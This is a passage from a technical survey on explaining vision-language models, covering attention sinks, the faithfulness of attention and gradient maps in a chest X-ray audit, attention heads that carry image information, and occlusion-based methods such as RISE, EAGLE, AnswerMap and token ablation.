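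This resembles the outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in image encoders, but whether a VLM has sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the same image encoder and different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an average of about four tokens per image received 66%.

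Large activations do not identify sinks in every model. Zhang and colleagues tested a related measure, the length of the token's vector, and found that it worked in only some model families. The direction of the token's key, the vector that is compared with queries, was a better sign. In all seven models with substantial sinks, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text token that attracted the most attention. When the researchers gave that text token's key to eight random image tokens, those eight received more than 90% of the attention within the image.

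The researchers could therefore remove a sink by editing its key without changing its content. In four of the seven models, the attention went back to the text sink and the answers stayed nearly the same, with accuracy changing by no more than three percentage points. The maps changed far more, as the table shows for images where the relevant object's position was known.

| Model | Most-attended image token inside the object's box, before | After removing sinks |
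|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% |

The sinks do matter in the other three models, which belong to the Gemma-4 family. Most Gemma-4 layers can attend only to nearby positions, and the text sink is often too far away, so image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens have vectors of ordinary length and account for most of attention's output in their layers. Removing them substantially changed Gemma-4-12B's output but did not move the brightest point onto the object. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a bright patch in the background is meaningless without testing it on the model being studied.

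### An audit on chest X-rays

If a medical VLM reports an enlarged heart and its heat map highlights the heart, a doctor might reasonably trust the answer more. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether such maps justify that trust. They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions that answer more consistently when someone rewords the question. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and the chest X-ray specialist CheXagent.

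The controls were two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. Their maps came from Grad-CAM, which weights a classifier's internal feature maps by their gradients. If the classifiers passed the tests, that would show the tests were possible to pass.

The first test compared attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset. The researchers averaged MedGemma's attention from the last text token over all heads in layers 10 to 20, and kept the top tenth of the map. This region's coverage of the true box was 0.037, lower than its coverage of a shifted box (0.042), a randomly sized box (0.048) or a box placed far away (0.052). Other ranges of layers gave the same pattern.

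The second test used 643 images from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined findings pixel by pixel. No method put more than 22% of a VLM's map inside the outline. Rollout put 7.3% there, about as much as it put inside outlines from other images. Gradient-weighted attention placed its brightest point inside the outline most often, in up to 51% of cases, while Qwen3-VL's raw attention never did. Both classifiers did significantly better on the true outlines than on shuffled ones by every measure.

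These two tests measured agreement with radiologists, but a map can be faithful to the model without agreeing with them. The third test measured how much the model's answer depended on each of 256 image patches. The researchers covered each patch in turn with grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this occlusion map and the attention map, which is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

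| Model | Correlation of raw attention with occlusion effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

Other maps did no better. For the original MedGemma, the correlations with the size of each occlusion effect, regardless of direction, were −0.263 for raw attention, −0.257 for rollout, −0.243 for gradient-weighted attention and −0.276 for integrated gradients.

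LLaVA-RAD's positive result is misleading because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding patches therefore had almost no effect, and the model's attention correlated with differences too small to matter. Qwen3-VL's attention map was plausible but not faithful. On PadChest, 19.8% of its attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes, but only 3.1% of the occlusion effect did, so the map would have reassured a radiologist more than the model's behaviour justified.

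The audit has several limits. Grey is an arbitrary filling, although the correlation was not positive under any of the fillings the researchers tried. The 16 × 16 grid can blur findings smaller than a patch, and memory limits reduced the grid to 8 × 8 for Qwen3-VL. The sign of the correlation also depends on the dataset. On 300 questions from another dataset, VinDr-CXR, all three versions of MedGemma had slightly positive correlations, between 0.053 and 0.061. All these values are close to zero, so the safest conclusion is that attention gives little information about which patches matter, rather than that it reliably picks out the wrong ones.

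Hiding one patch at a time is also a hard test for large findings, because the remaining patches carry much of the same information. A map that correctly highlighted an enlarged heart could therefore correlate poorly with the occlusion effects. The classifiers would have been a useful check on this, but Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report the occlusion correlation for them.

Saying that the classifiers "pass" the other tests also overstates their lead over the VLMs. DenseNet put 20.9% of its map inside the radiologists' outlines, so the 22% ceiling does not separate the VLMs from this control. The brightest point of DenseNet's map was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 39.7% for gradient-weighted attention in one fine-tuned MedGemma. On an insertion test, DenseNet's map beat a random ranking by 0.024, and the VLMs' maps differed from random by no more than that.

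CheXagent does not make its attention weights available, so the researchers hid the region the radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. Hiding the boxed region had a much larger effect on VinDr-CXR, but there was no detectable difference on PadChest. A VLM can therefore depend on the right region, at least on some data, even when no attention map is available.

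Results from other tasks are less discouraging. Yuan and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on general visual questions. On the VisualPuzzles dataset, rollout had the best insertion score (0.622, against 0.617 for their own method) and the second-best deletion score. It ranked nearer the middle on some other measures. Rollout's failure on X-rays therefore does not show that it fails everywhere, but scoring well against other methods is a weaker test than predicting the effect of hiding a patch.

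### Does focused attention mean a correct answer?

Some people use attention maps only to flag answers that may be wrong, not to explain them. They assume that a model whose attention is concentrated in one place is more reliable than one whose attention is scattered.

Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured how spread out the attention was and how many separate clusters it formed, and compared both with whether the answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for the number of clusters. A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. (Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same figures from the same questions, so the two papers amount to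 one study.)

A more elaborate classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA did better. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it would rank the correct one higher 72.5% of the time. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations at a single layer would do so 95.6% of the time. The attention weights therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person looking at a heat map is unlikely to find it.

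These results do not show that the maps are unfaithful, because a model can use the region a map highlights and still misread it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often attend to the right evidence even when the final answer is wrong. Attention sinks may also contribute to the weak correlation, since one irrelevant token that absorbs most of the attention can make a map look focused.

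Mann and colleagues also found that hiding the most-attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. A model's answers can therefore depend on the patches it attends to even when the layout of its attention is useless for predicting errors.

### Some heads do carry image information

Averaging over heads may be part of the problem. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and only a small minority may bring image information to the answer. A map of those heads' attention alone might be more informative, if an experimenter could find them.

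Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, looked for these heads in ten VLMs. For each model, they used 200 photos whose main object it named correctly when asked. To disable one head's access to the image, they replaced the keys and values it read from the image tokens with averages.

Disabling a single head did very little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases, probably because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers therefore disabled many different groups of heads and recorded the score of the correct word each time. They rescaled this score to 0 with every head disabled and 1 with every head intact, and fitted a linear model to the results:

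$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and the matching entry of $\theta$ estimates how much that head contributes. Predicted and measured scores had a correlation above 0.88 in every model. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. They stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the question or used sketches instead of photos.

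A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how much it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early-layer heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing. Choosing heads by their image attention, or averaging over all heads, therefore mixes useful heads with ones that contribute little.

Attention was a better guide to which image tokens mattered. When the researchers repeated the procedure with image tokens in place of heads, a token's contribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B correlated at 0.70 with its weight in a weighted attention map. Many tokens with high attention still contributed little, and some background tokens contributed a lot. This relationship is much stronger than the one in the X-ray audit, but the task was easier. Disabling tokens in groups also avoids some of the problems redundancy causes when an experimenter hides one patch at a time.

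Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, searched for attention heads that follow what the model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score was the average attention it gave to the panel they were asking about. The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152 in the model, were concentrated in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

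They then forced these 100 heads to attend to a chosen panel without changing the question. The answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% with random other heads (chance is 16.7%). In ordinary photos, forcing the heads to attend to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the other heads. The method worked less well in models trained with a frozen image encoder, reaching 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B.

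This shows that attention can control an answer, but not that the model normally relies on these particular heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested the two claims separately on the same model. In the first test, they directed the attention of a set of heads to either the right picture or a wrong one in a grid of four, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. Gaze heads did no better than random heads from the same layers. Results for the random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with just one random set, like Gandikota and Bau's, can't show that a chosen set is special.

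In the second test, the researchers stopped the chosen heads from reading the image. Blocking the gaze heads made no detectable difference to the model's ability to say what a photo showed. But they also chose heads a second way, by asking the model to find a named object and measuring attention from the words of that request instead of from the last token. Blocking these 100 heads lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while blocking random heads from the same layers barely lowered it.

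Qwen3-VL-8B needs certain attention heads to read the image, but a researcher can easily pick the wrong ones. Measuring attention from different text tokens changed about half of the top 100 heads. The best tokens to use may also depend on the model and the task. Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, image information went straight to the last few tokens before the answer, and almost none passed through the words of the question.

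Even well-chosen heads account for only part of the process. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) separated the heads involved in several steps of describing an image. Gandikota and Bau's top 100 heads included 23 of the 32 that read the next item, but only 3 of the 18 in the "binding, query and key" group and none of the 16 language heads. A map of gaze heads can therefore show where the model is reading at a given moment, but little about how the model chose that place or what it did with the information.

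### When a map can be used

An attention or gradient map takes little compute and is best used to choose which regions to test. Researchers can then test a highlighted region by hiding it and comparing the effect on the output with the effect of hiding other regions of the same size.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) ran this check on a model with a component trained to pick out relevant regions. Accuracy on a test of fine visual detail fell from 83.8% to 77.7% when the researchers masked random regions, and to 36.5% when they masked the same number of regions selected using that component's attention. The roughly 41-point difference is good evidence that the model relied on those regions. Raw attention in an ordinary VLM may identify such regions much less well. In a similar check in *AnswerMap* (2026), hiding the regions with the most attention changed 18.8% of correct answers to questions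 about text in photos, compared with 8.2% for random regions.

Before running the check, an experimenter should withhold the image to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, as with LLaVA-RAD, no map can locate image evidence for the answer. With attention maps, it also helps to look for attention sinks and to use only heads whose removal affects the answer, as measured on a separate set of images. With integrated gradients, the experimenter should repeat the calculation with several baselines and trust only the regions that score highly under most of them.

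If hiding the highlighted region doesn't change the model's answer, the map may still be partly right. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, which found that attention is more faithful for some inputs than for others, and that often none of the attended regions is necessary on its own. In a photo with two cats on the bed, for example, hiding one cat may not change the answer because the other is still visible. The experimenter can then hide both cats, or cover everything except one cat.

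## What can be learned by hiding parts of the image?

Hiding a region is a way to check a map made by some other method, as in the chest X-ray audit, but it can also produce the map in the first place. In the simplest procedure, occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, the experimenter slides a grey square over the photo, runs the model at each position, and records how far the probability of the answer falls:

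$$\text{score}(i) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full image}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image without region } i)$$

This takes no gradients or attention weights. The experimenter only has to edit the input and read the output probability. (The same procedure works for stretches of sound, which a later section covers.)

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with their deletion and insertion tests, hides many parts at once. It starts from a 7 × 7 grid and makes each cell visible or hidden with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photo with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount, and darkens the photo wherever the grid is hidden. After $N$ such masks, the score of a pixel $\lambda$ is

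$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the answer's probability for the photo $I$ under mask $M_i$, $M_i(\lambda)$ is how visible the pixel is in that mask, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility, here ½. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges, this is just the mean probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

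RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, used 4,000 masks per map for one classifier and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. On ResNet50, its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.662 for a sliding square. RISE also works for captions if the experimenter fixes the preceding words and scores the next one. For a photo captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", this gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

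### Two dogs

Suppose a photo shows two dogs and the question is "Is there a dog?". The numbers are invented.

| Dogs visible | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.97 |
| Left only | 0.96 |
| Right only | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.08 |

As with the two cats on the bed, hiding both dogs lowers the probability by 0.89, but hiding either one alone has almost no effect (0.01). An occlusion map would therefore be almost blank.

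RISE does better here. If each mask shows or hides each dog independently, the mean probability over masks that show the left dog is (0.97 + 0.96)/2 = 0.965. A piece of wall has no effect, so its mean covers all four rows and is about 0.74. Both dogs therefore stand out, but only because a quarter of the masks hide both. With five dogs, only one mask in 32 would hide them all, and the gap between dog and wall would shrink to less than 0.03, which could easily be smaller than the sampling noise.

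### Searching for a set of regions

EAGLE, the method from Chen and colleagues, searches for a good combination instead of averaging over random ones. It first divides the photo into 64 superpixels, which are small regions whose borders follow edges in the picture. The experimenter chooses which words of the model's answer to explain and holds the answer fixed, so that every run measures the probability of the same words. Write $V$ for all the regions, $S$ for a set of them, and $p_t(S)$ for the probability of the $t$-th chosen word when only $S$ is visible. The set's score is

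$$F(S) = \sum_t p_t(S) + \sum_t \big(1 - p_t(V \setminus S)\big)$$

The first sum is high if the set is sufficient for the words, and the second if it is necessary.

EAGLE ranks regions greedily. It scores every region alone and keeps the one with the highest $F$, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest $F$ together with those already chosen, until all 64 are ranked. If each dog is one superpixel, a dog alone scores 0.96 + (1 − 0.96) = 1.00 and a piece of wall scores 0.08 + (1 − 0.97) = 0.11, so a dog comes first. This is due to the sufficiency term, since the necessity term is almost the same for a dog (0.04) as for wall (0.03). Adding the other dog raises the score to 0.97 + (1 − 0.08) = 1.89, while adding wall leaves it at 1.00, so the other dog comes second.

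For 64 regions, the search makes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations. Each evaluation runs the model twice, once with only the set visible and once with only the set hidden, for a total of 4,160 runs. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 4,090 to 4,250 runs per image for greedy search on two VLMs, which agrees with this total.

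Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods. These are the results for captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 15 s | 37 GB |
| IGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 s | 48 GB |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 s | 16 GB |

On captions, EAGLE beat the better of its rivals by 20.0% for insertion and 13.4% for deletion, averaged over three models. The paper's headline gains on visual questions are similar, at 20.6% and 8.1%, but they cover only words whose score changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was hidden. Over all words, the gains were 2.6% to 9.0% for insertion and 3.0% to 3.8% for deletion. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to answers that depend more on reasoning and the language prior than on the image.

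EAGLE does better partly because its search maximises almost the same quantities that the tests measure. Its rankings are still more faithful in the narrow sense that most VLM papers use, and they show how much the gradient maps missed. They are less informative about whether the model used the highly ranked regions when given the intact photo, because the search and the tests both rely on masked images.

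The coloured map is also less trustworthy than the ranking. The pseudocode in the paper's supplement gives the first region the top score and each later region the previous region's score minus the change in $F$ from adding the new region. Adding the second dog changes $F$ by 0.89 and adding the wall next does not change it, so both get the same score and the same colour.

### Image or language prior?

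Chen and colleagues also use the ranking to estimate how much each word relies on the image. They reveal the regions in order and track the word's probability. With $p_t(r)$ as the probability when the top $r$ regions are visible, the score is

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{64}\Big(p_t(r) - \min_{1 \le j \le 64} p_t(j)\Big)$$

A word such as "of", which the preceding words make almost certain, scores about zero because its probability barely changes as regions of the image appear. A word whose probability climbs scores high. Chen and colleagues prefer this method to comparing the word's probability with the full image and with no image, because the probability can rise and then fall as regions appear, leaving those two values misleadingly close.

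However, the formula's minimum leaves out the blank image and starts at one visible region. If the first superpixel alone raises the probability of "dog" from 0.10 to 0.90 and the probability then stays there, every term is zero, and the word appears to come from the language prior even though it depends on a single region. Including the blank image in the minimum would fix this. The supplement's pseudocode also defines the score differently, by subtracting each probability from the maximum, so anyone reusing the measure should check which version the code computes.

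### Explaining hallucinated objects

A VLM hallucinates an object when it reports something that isn't in the photo. Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on questions from RePOPE about whether a named object is present, choosing ones that the model had answered wrongly in either direction. They ran EAGLE's search for the correct answer instead of the model's own, then removed the regions that seemed responsible for the error until the answer changed. With at most a tenth of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected about twice the share of errors that the best rival method did, in all three models. In one photo, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, but detected it after they removed the head of the fork.

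These examples are convincing, but a corrected answer doesn't always mean that the search found the cause of the error. The search uses the correct answer and tries thousands of masks, and there are only two possible answers, so a mask could correct the answer by chance. The mask can also add evidence. With a mask in place, Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer to "yes" about a truck that it had missed, and described the truck as partly hidden by the mask, which it called "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The mask may have exposed the truck by removing a distraction, or it may have suggested that something was behind it.

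Gu and colleagues made this kind of repair much faster. A greedy search commits to the best single region first, so it can miss regions that are useful only together. Their method, TRACE, instead samples sets of 10 regions out of 64. It tries 32 sets in each of five rounds, and after each round it favours regions that appeared in the best fifth of the sets. With these 160 masks it corrected 255 of 270 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-1.5-7B, in about 16 and 22 seconds per image. TRACE is impressive at repairing errors but less good at explaining them, because when the object is absent, showing the model only 10 regions will often remove whatever misled it, along with most of the photo.

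### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* replaces the search with direct questions. The program cuts the photo into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows each strip to the model alone, asking whether the thing in the user's query is present. It reads the model's scores for "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a probability. The score of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of two such probabilities:

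$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

An 8 × 8 map therefore takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion (one per cell and one for the intact photo). The method also works when the evidence is redundant, as in a photo of two dogs, because a strip that contains either dog should get a "yes".

The paper tests the maps in two ways, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. In the first test, the researchers asked the model to point to the thing a phrase describes, then measured the probability that the map ranked the cell the model pointed to above a random one (the AUC, where chance is 0.5). In the second, they greyed out the map's top 8 of 64 cells for questions the model had answered correctly and counted how many answers changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photos, and GQA questions are about objects and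 their relations.

| Method | AUC at the model's own point | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient relevancy (T-MM) | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

A variant that multiplies a 3 × 3 map by a 5 × 5 map, also for 16 runs, reached an AUC of 0.85.

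AnswerMap's lead over occlusion on the deletion test depends on the model. It was 4.6 percentage points on TextVQA for this model but less than one point for each of the three other models in the paper. Occlusion is almost as good at finding regions the answer depends on, so the main advantage of the strips on this test is that they need a quarter as many runs.

### Does the strip map explain the original answer?

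When a strip is shown alone, the model gets a new prompt that quotes the user's question but not the model's answer. If a user asks "What colour is the dog's collar?" and the model replies "red", the prompt for each strip asks whether "What colour is the dog's collar?" is present in it. The wording is odd, but the deletion results suggest that the model responds as if asked whether the strip is relevant to the question. Because the prompt leaves out the answer, the map would be the same if the model had replied "blue". The map can show where the model finds the subject of the question, but not why it chose one answer over another. Occlusion and EAGLE don't have this limitation, since they score a particular answer.

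The pointing test compares two ways of asking where something is, so it can't show whether the model used that part of the image to answer. A model could locate the collar correctly both times and still say "red" because most collars in its training data were red. Only the deletion test checks whether the original answer depended on that part of the image, and nearly half of the TextVQA answers stayed the same after the deletion.

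*AnswerMap* hid the whole image to find out which correct answers had needed it. Deleting only the mapped region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that didn't. The height of the map's peak did not predict which group an answer belonged to (AUC 0.49). The paper argues that its design guarantees reliance on the image. This is true of a location calculated from the map but not of the model's original answer, so an experimenter still has to hide the whole image to check whether that answer needed it.

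The peak is more useful for questions about whether an object exists, where the strip question and the original question are nearly the same. On the POPE benchmark, the model output "yes" 4,006 times, including 223 times for objects that were absent. The peak separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUC of 0.83.

Multiplying rows by columns also limits what the map can represent. Suppose one dog is in row 2, column 3 and the other is in row 7, column 6, and each strip that contains a dog scores 0.9. The dogs' cells score 0.81, but so do two empty cells, at row 2, column 6 and row 7, column 3. This will happen for any scores, because

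$$M_{2,3}\,M_{7,6} = M_{2,6}\,M_{7,3}$$

Both sides are the product of the same four strip probabilities, so the map cannot be high at both dogs and low at both crossings. Multiplying maps from several grids doesn't help, since the result is still a row profile times a column profile. The paper acknowledges this limit. Four more runs, each showing the model only one of the four bright cells, would settle which cells contain dogs.

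Narrow strips can also remove context that a question needs. For "the dog next to the bench", a strip may contain the dog but not the bench. In the paper's experiments, the map agreed most with the model's pointing at six strips in each direction and barely agreed at 40.

### Models without open weights

Hiding parts of the input is possible even when a closed model is available only through a programming interface (API). Methods that read or edit attention weights, gradients or activations cannot normally be used there, because the companies selling access do not usually expose them. *AnswerMap* hid parts of images sent to OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through the API, using only the probabilities of the first word. For "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", an 8 × 8 map from 16 calls covered two trucks, and a map that combined several grids, from 58 calls, narrowed this to the right one. The paper tried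 only a few examples on GPT-6-sol and ran no deletion test on them, so these results do not show how faithful the maps are for that model.

Some interfaces return only text, so they can't be used with EAGLE, which needs the probability of every chosen word in a fixed answer, not just the first. PixelSHAP, introduced in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025), needs only the text. It outlines the objects in a photo with a segmentation program, hides them singly and in sampled combinations, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original by converting both into vectors. It then estimates a Shapley value for each object. The top-scoring object was the intended one in 60.6% of images for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 37.5% for always choosing the most central object. But GPT-4o had picked the intended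 objects when it wrote the questions, so this test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Comparing whole answers is also crude, because "Yes" and "Yes, a brown dog on the grass" differ a good deal as text.

A model may also word its answer differently each time. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) therefore sampled five descriptions of each photo and five of each version with an object removed. An object's score is one minus the average similarity between the two sets. Because two descriptions of the same photo differ, even an object with no effect scores above zero, but this raises the scores of all the objects in a photo by about the same amount and should not change their ranking. Across 307 scenes and 19 open and closed models, the object that had the largest effect on a model's descriptions also had the largest effect on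 people's in 57% to 65% of scenes. Two groups of people agreed on the top object in 73% of scenes. The models' descriptions depended more on large objects than people's did.

### What to put in the hole

All of these methods except AnswerMap, which crops the photo, have the blank-image problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the source of the flatworm that a classifier took for a crossword puzzle, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage this can do. They used LIME to explain ResNet-50's predictions, with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more than random choices would. Deletion tests were also unreliable, because blacking out random regions changed the predictions about as fast as blacking out the ones LIME ranked highest.

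Vision transformers, the type of encoder in most VLMs, can avoid this problem because an experimenter can drop a patch before the encoder processes it, without replacing it. When Jain and colleagues did this, LIME's explanations clearly beat random ones. Dropping patches requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't possible through an API.

The fill seems to affect VLMs less, at least on average. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes a detector that masks 30% of the image. With LLaVA-1.5, its AUROC was 87.97% with grey masks and 87.23% with black ones. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the top cells changed 54.0% of TextVQA answers, and turning them grey changed 53.4%. But individual maps can change a lot even when the average is stable, and people usually want to interpret an individual map.

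The shape of a mask also gives information about what it hides. Goldshmidt notes that a mask that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette, so a dog-shaped grey patch is still evidence of a dog. A rectangular mask removes the silhouette but also covers neighbouring objects. For GPT-4o, PixelSHAP found the intended object in 57.6% of images with outline masks and 53.2% with rectangular masks. Its best result, the 60.6% above, came from rectangular masks that left the neighbouring objects visible.

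Wen and colleagues avoided visible holes by using an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to erase each object and paint in a plausible background. They had 14 people check that the objects were gone. The result looks like an ordinary photo, so the model still receives a familiar kind of input. But the generator has to invent what was behind the object, so the score compares the real scene with one particular alternative. The method also doesn't cover objects that filled more than 30% of the photo. Wen and colleagues left these out, and erasing them might have made the generator invent too much.

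If a model's answer stays the same when part of an image is hidden, the rest of the image may contain the same evidence, or the model may be guessing. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masked the relevant part of each image and found that some models still described what was no longer visible. When asked what kind of container hung from a fishing hook, with that region masked, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision both gave details that the image no longer supported. An experimenter who checked only whether the answer changed might wrongly conclude that the model had found the same evidence elsewhere in the photo. Hiding the rest of the photo as well would show which explanation was correct.

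## Where is the image evidence held, and how does it reach the answer?

An experimenter has to intervene inside the model to find out which image tokens held the information about the cat after the encoder processed the photo, and which positions that information passed through before the model output the word "cat". Hiding the cat's pixels can't show either of these.

### Overwriting image tokens

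In a token ablation, the experimenter replaces chosen image tokens with an uninformative vector. Neo and colleagues did this between LLaVA-1.5's projector and the first layer of its language model. They used the average image token over 50,000 ImageNet photos as the replacement, so that it would resemble the vectors the model normally receives.

In the three tasks, the model described the photo, answered a yes/no question about whether an object was present, or answered an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong. The "long outliers" are image tokens with unusually long vectors, which Darcet and colleagues had linked to information about the whole image.

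| Tokens overwritten in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Descriptions broken | Yes/no answers broken | Open answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Long outliers | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Tokens on and around the object clearly matter most, but the adjacent tokens account for much of the effect. Ablating only the object's own tokens broke 33% of descriptions, no more than ablating 20 tokens chosen by integrated gradients. Evidence about a small object therefore seems to spread at least one patch beyond its outline, as expected from an encoder in which every patch can attend to every other.

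The choice of photos limits the conclusion. Neo and colleagues kept only objects that the model could no longer name under noise, and they chose photos with at most three annotated objects, in which the target appeared once and covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. This filter excludes photos in which the model could identify the object from its surroundings, and large or repeated objects, whose evidence may be spread over many more tokens. It doesn't guarantee the result, because the encoder could still have moved the information to distant tokens.

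The filtered set contains 4,318 photos, but the LLaVA-1.5 figures seem to be based on only about 40 photos and 90 open questions. The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, and those for open questions are multiples of 1/90.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, using 2,248 objects in 1,720 photos. They asked each model to list the objects in each photo. Overwriting an object's tokens reduced the share of objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named from 58% to 19%. Overwriting the same number of tokens chosen by integrated gradients reduced it only to 44%, and overwriting random tokens reduced it to 57%. In the newer InternVL3.5-8B, overwriting the object's tokens reduced the share from 83% to 33%, and overwriting the long outliers again made no difference.

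Schaumlöffel and colleagues also randomly shuffled the order of all the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B named slightly more objects than before (62%), but its success rate at drawing a box around a named object fell from 35% to 2%. The individual tokens therefore seem to contain information about an object's identity, while the model seems to depend on their order to locate it.

### The tokens that matter depend on the question

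Naming an object is an easy case for localisation because the answer is a property of one region. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks on the same 614 photos of household objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B either drew a box around a target object or classified the target's position as left of, right of, in front of or behind another object.

Overwriting the target's tokens cut success at drawing its box from 84.5% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the spatial question hardly moved, from 96.1% to 94.8%. When the researchers also overwrote the adjacent tokens, box-drawing fell to 2.6% and spatial accuracy to 89.7%. (They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B too, but it answered the spatial questions at chance, so its results on them are uninformative.)

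Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial answers need only a coarse layout of the scene. That may be right, but replacing the object's tokens with identical average vectors might also have shown the model roughly where the object stood, which is enough to answer "left". Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they stopped all later tokens from reading the object's tokens in every layer, which would also hide the cluster of identical vectors, performance on both tasks fell more than with any block limited to a few layers.

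### Influential tokens outside the object

The ablation results seem to conflict with the finding by Kumar S and colleagues that a single encoder token's influence had almost no relation to how much it overlapped the relevant object. In one of their examples, corrupting the photo lowered the score, and restoring a token with very little overlap recovered 72% of the loss.

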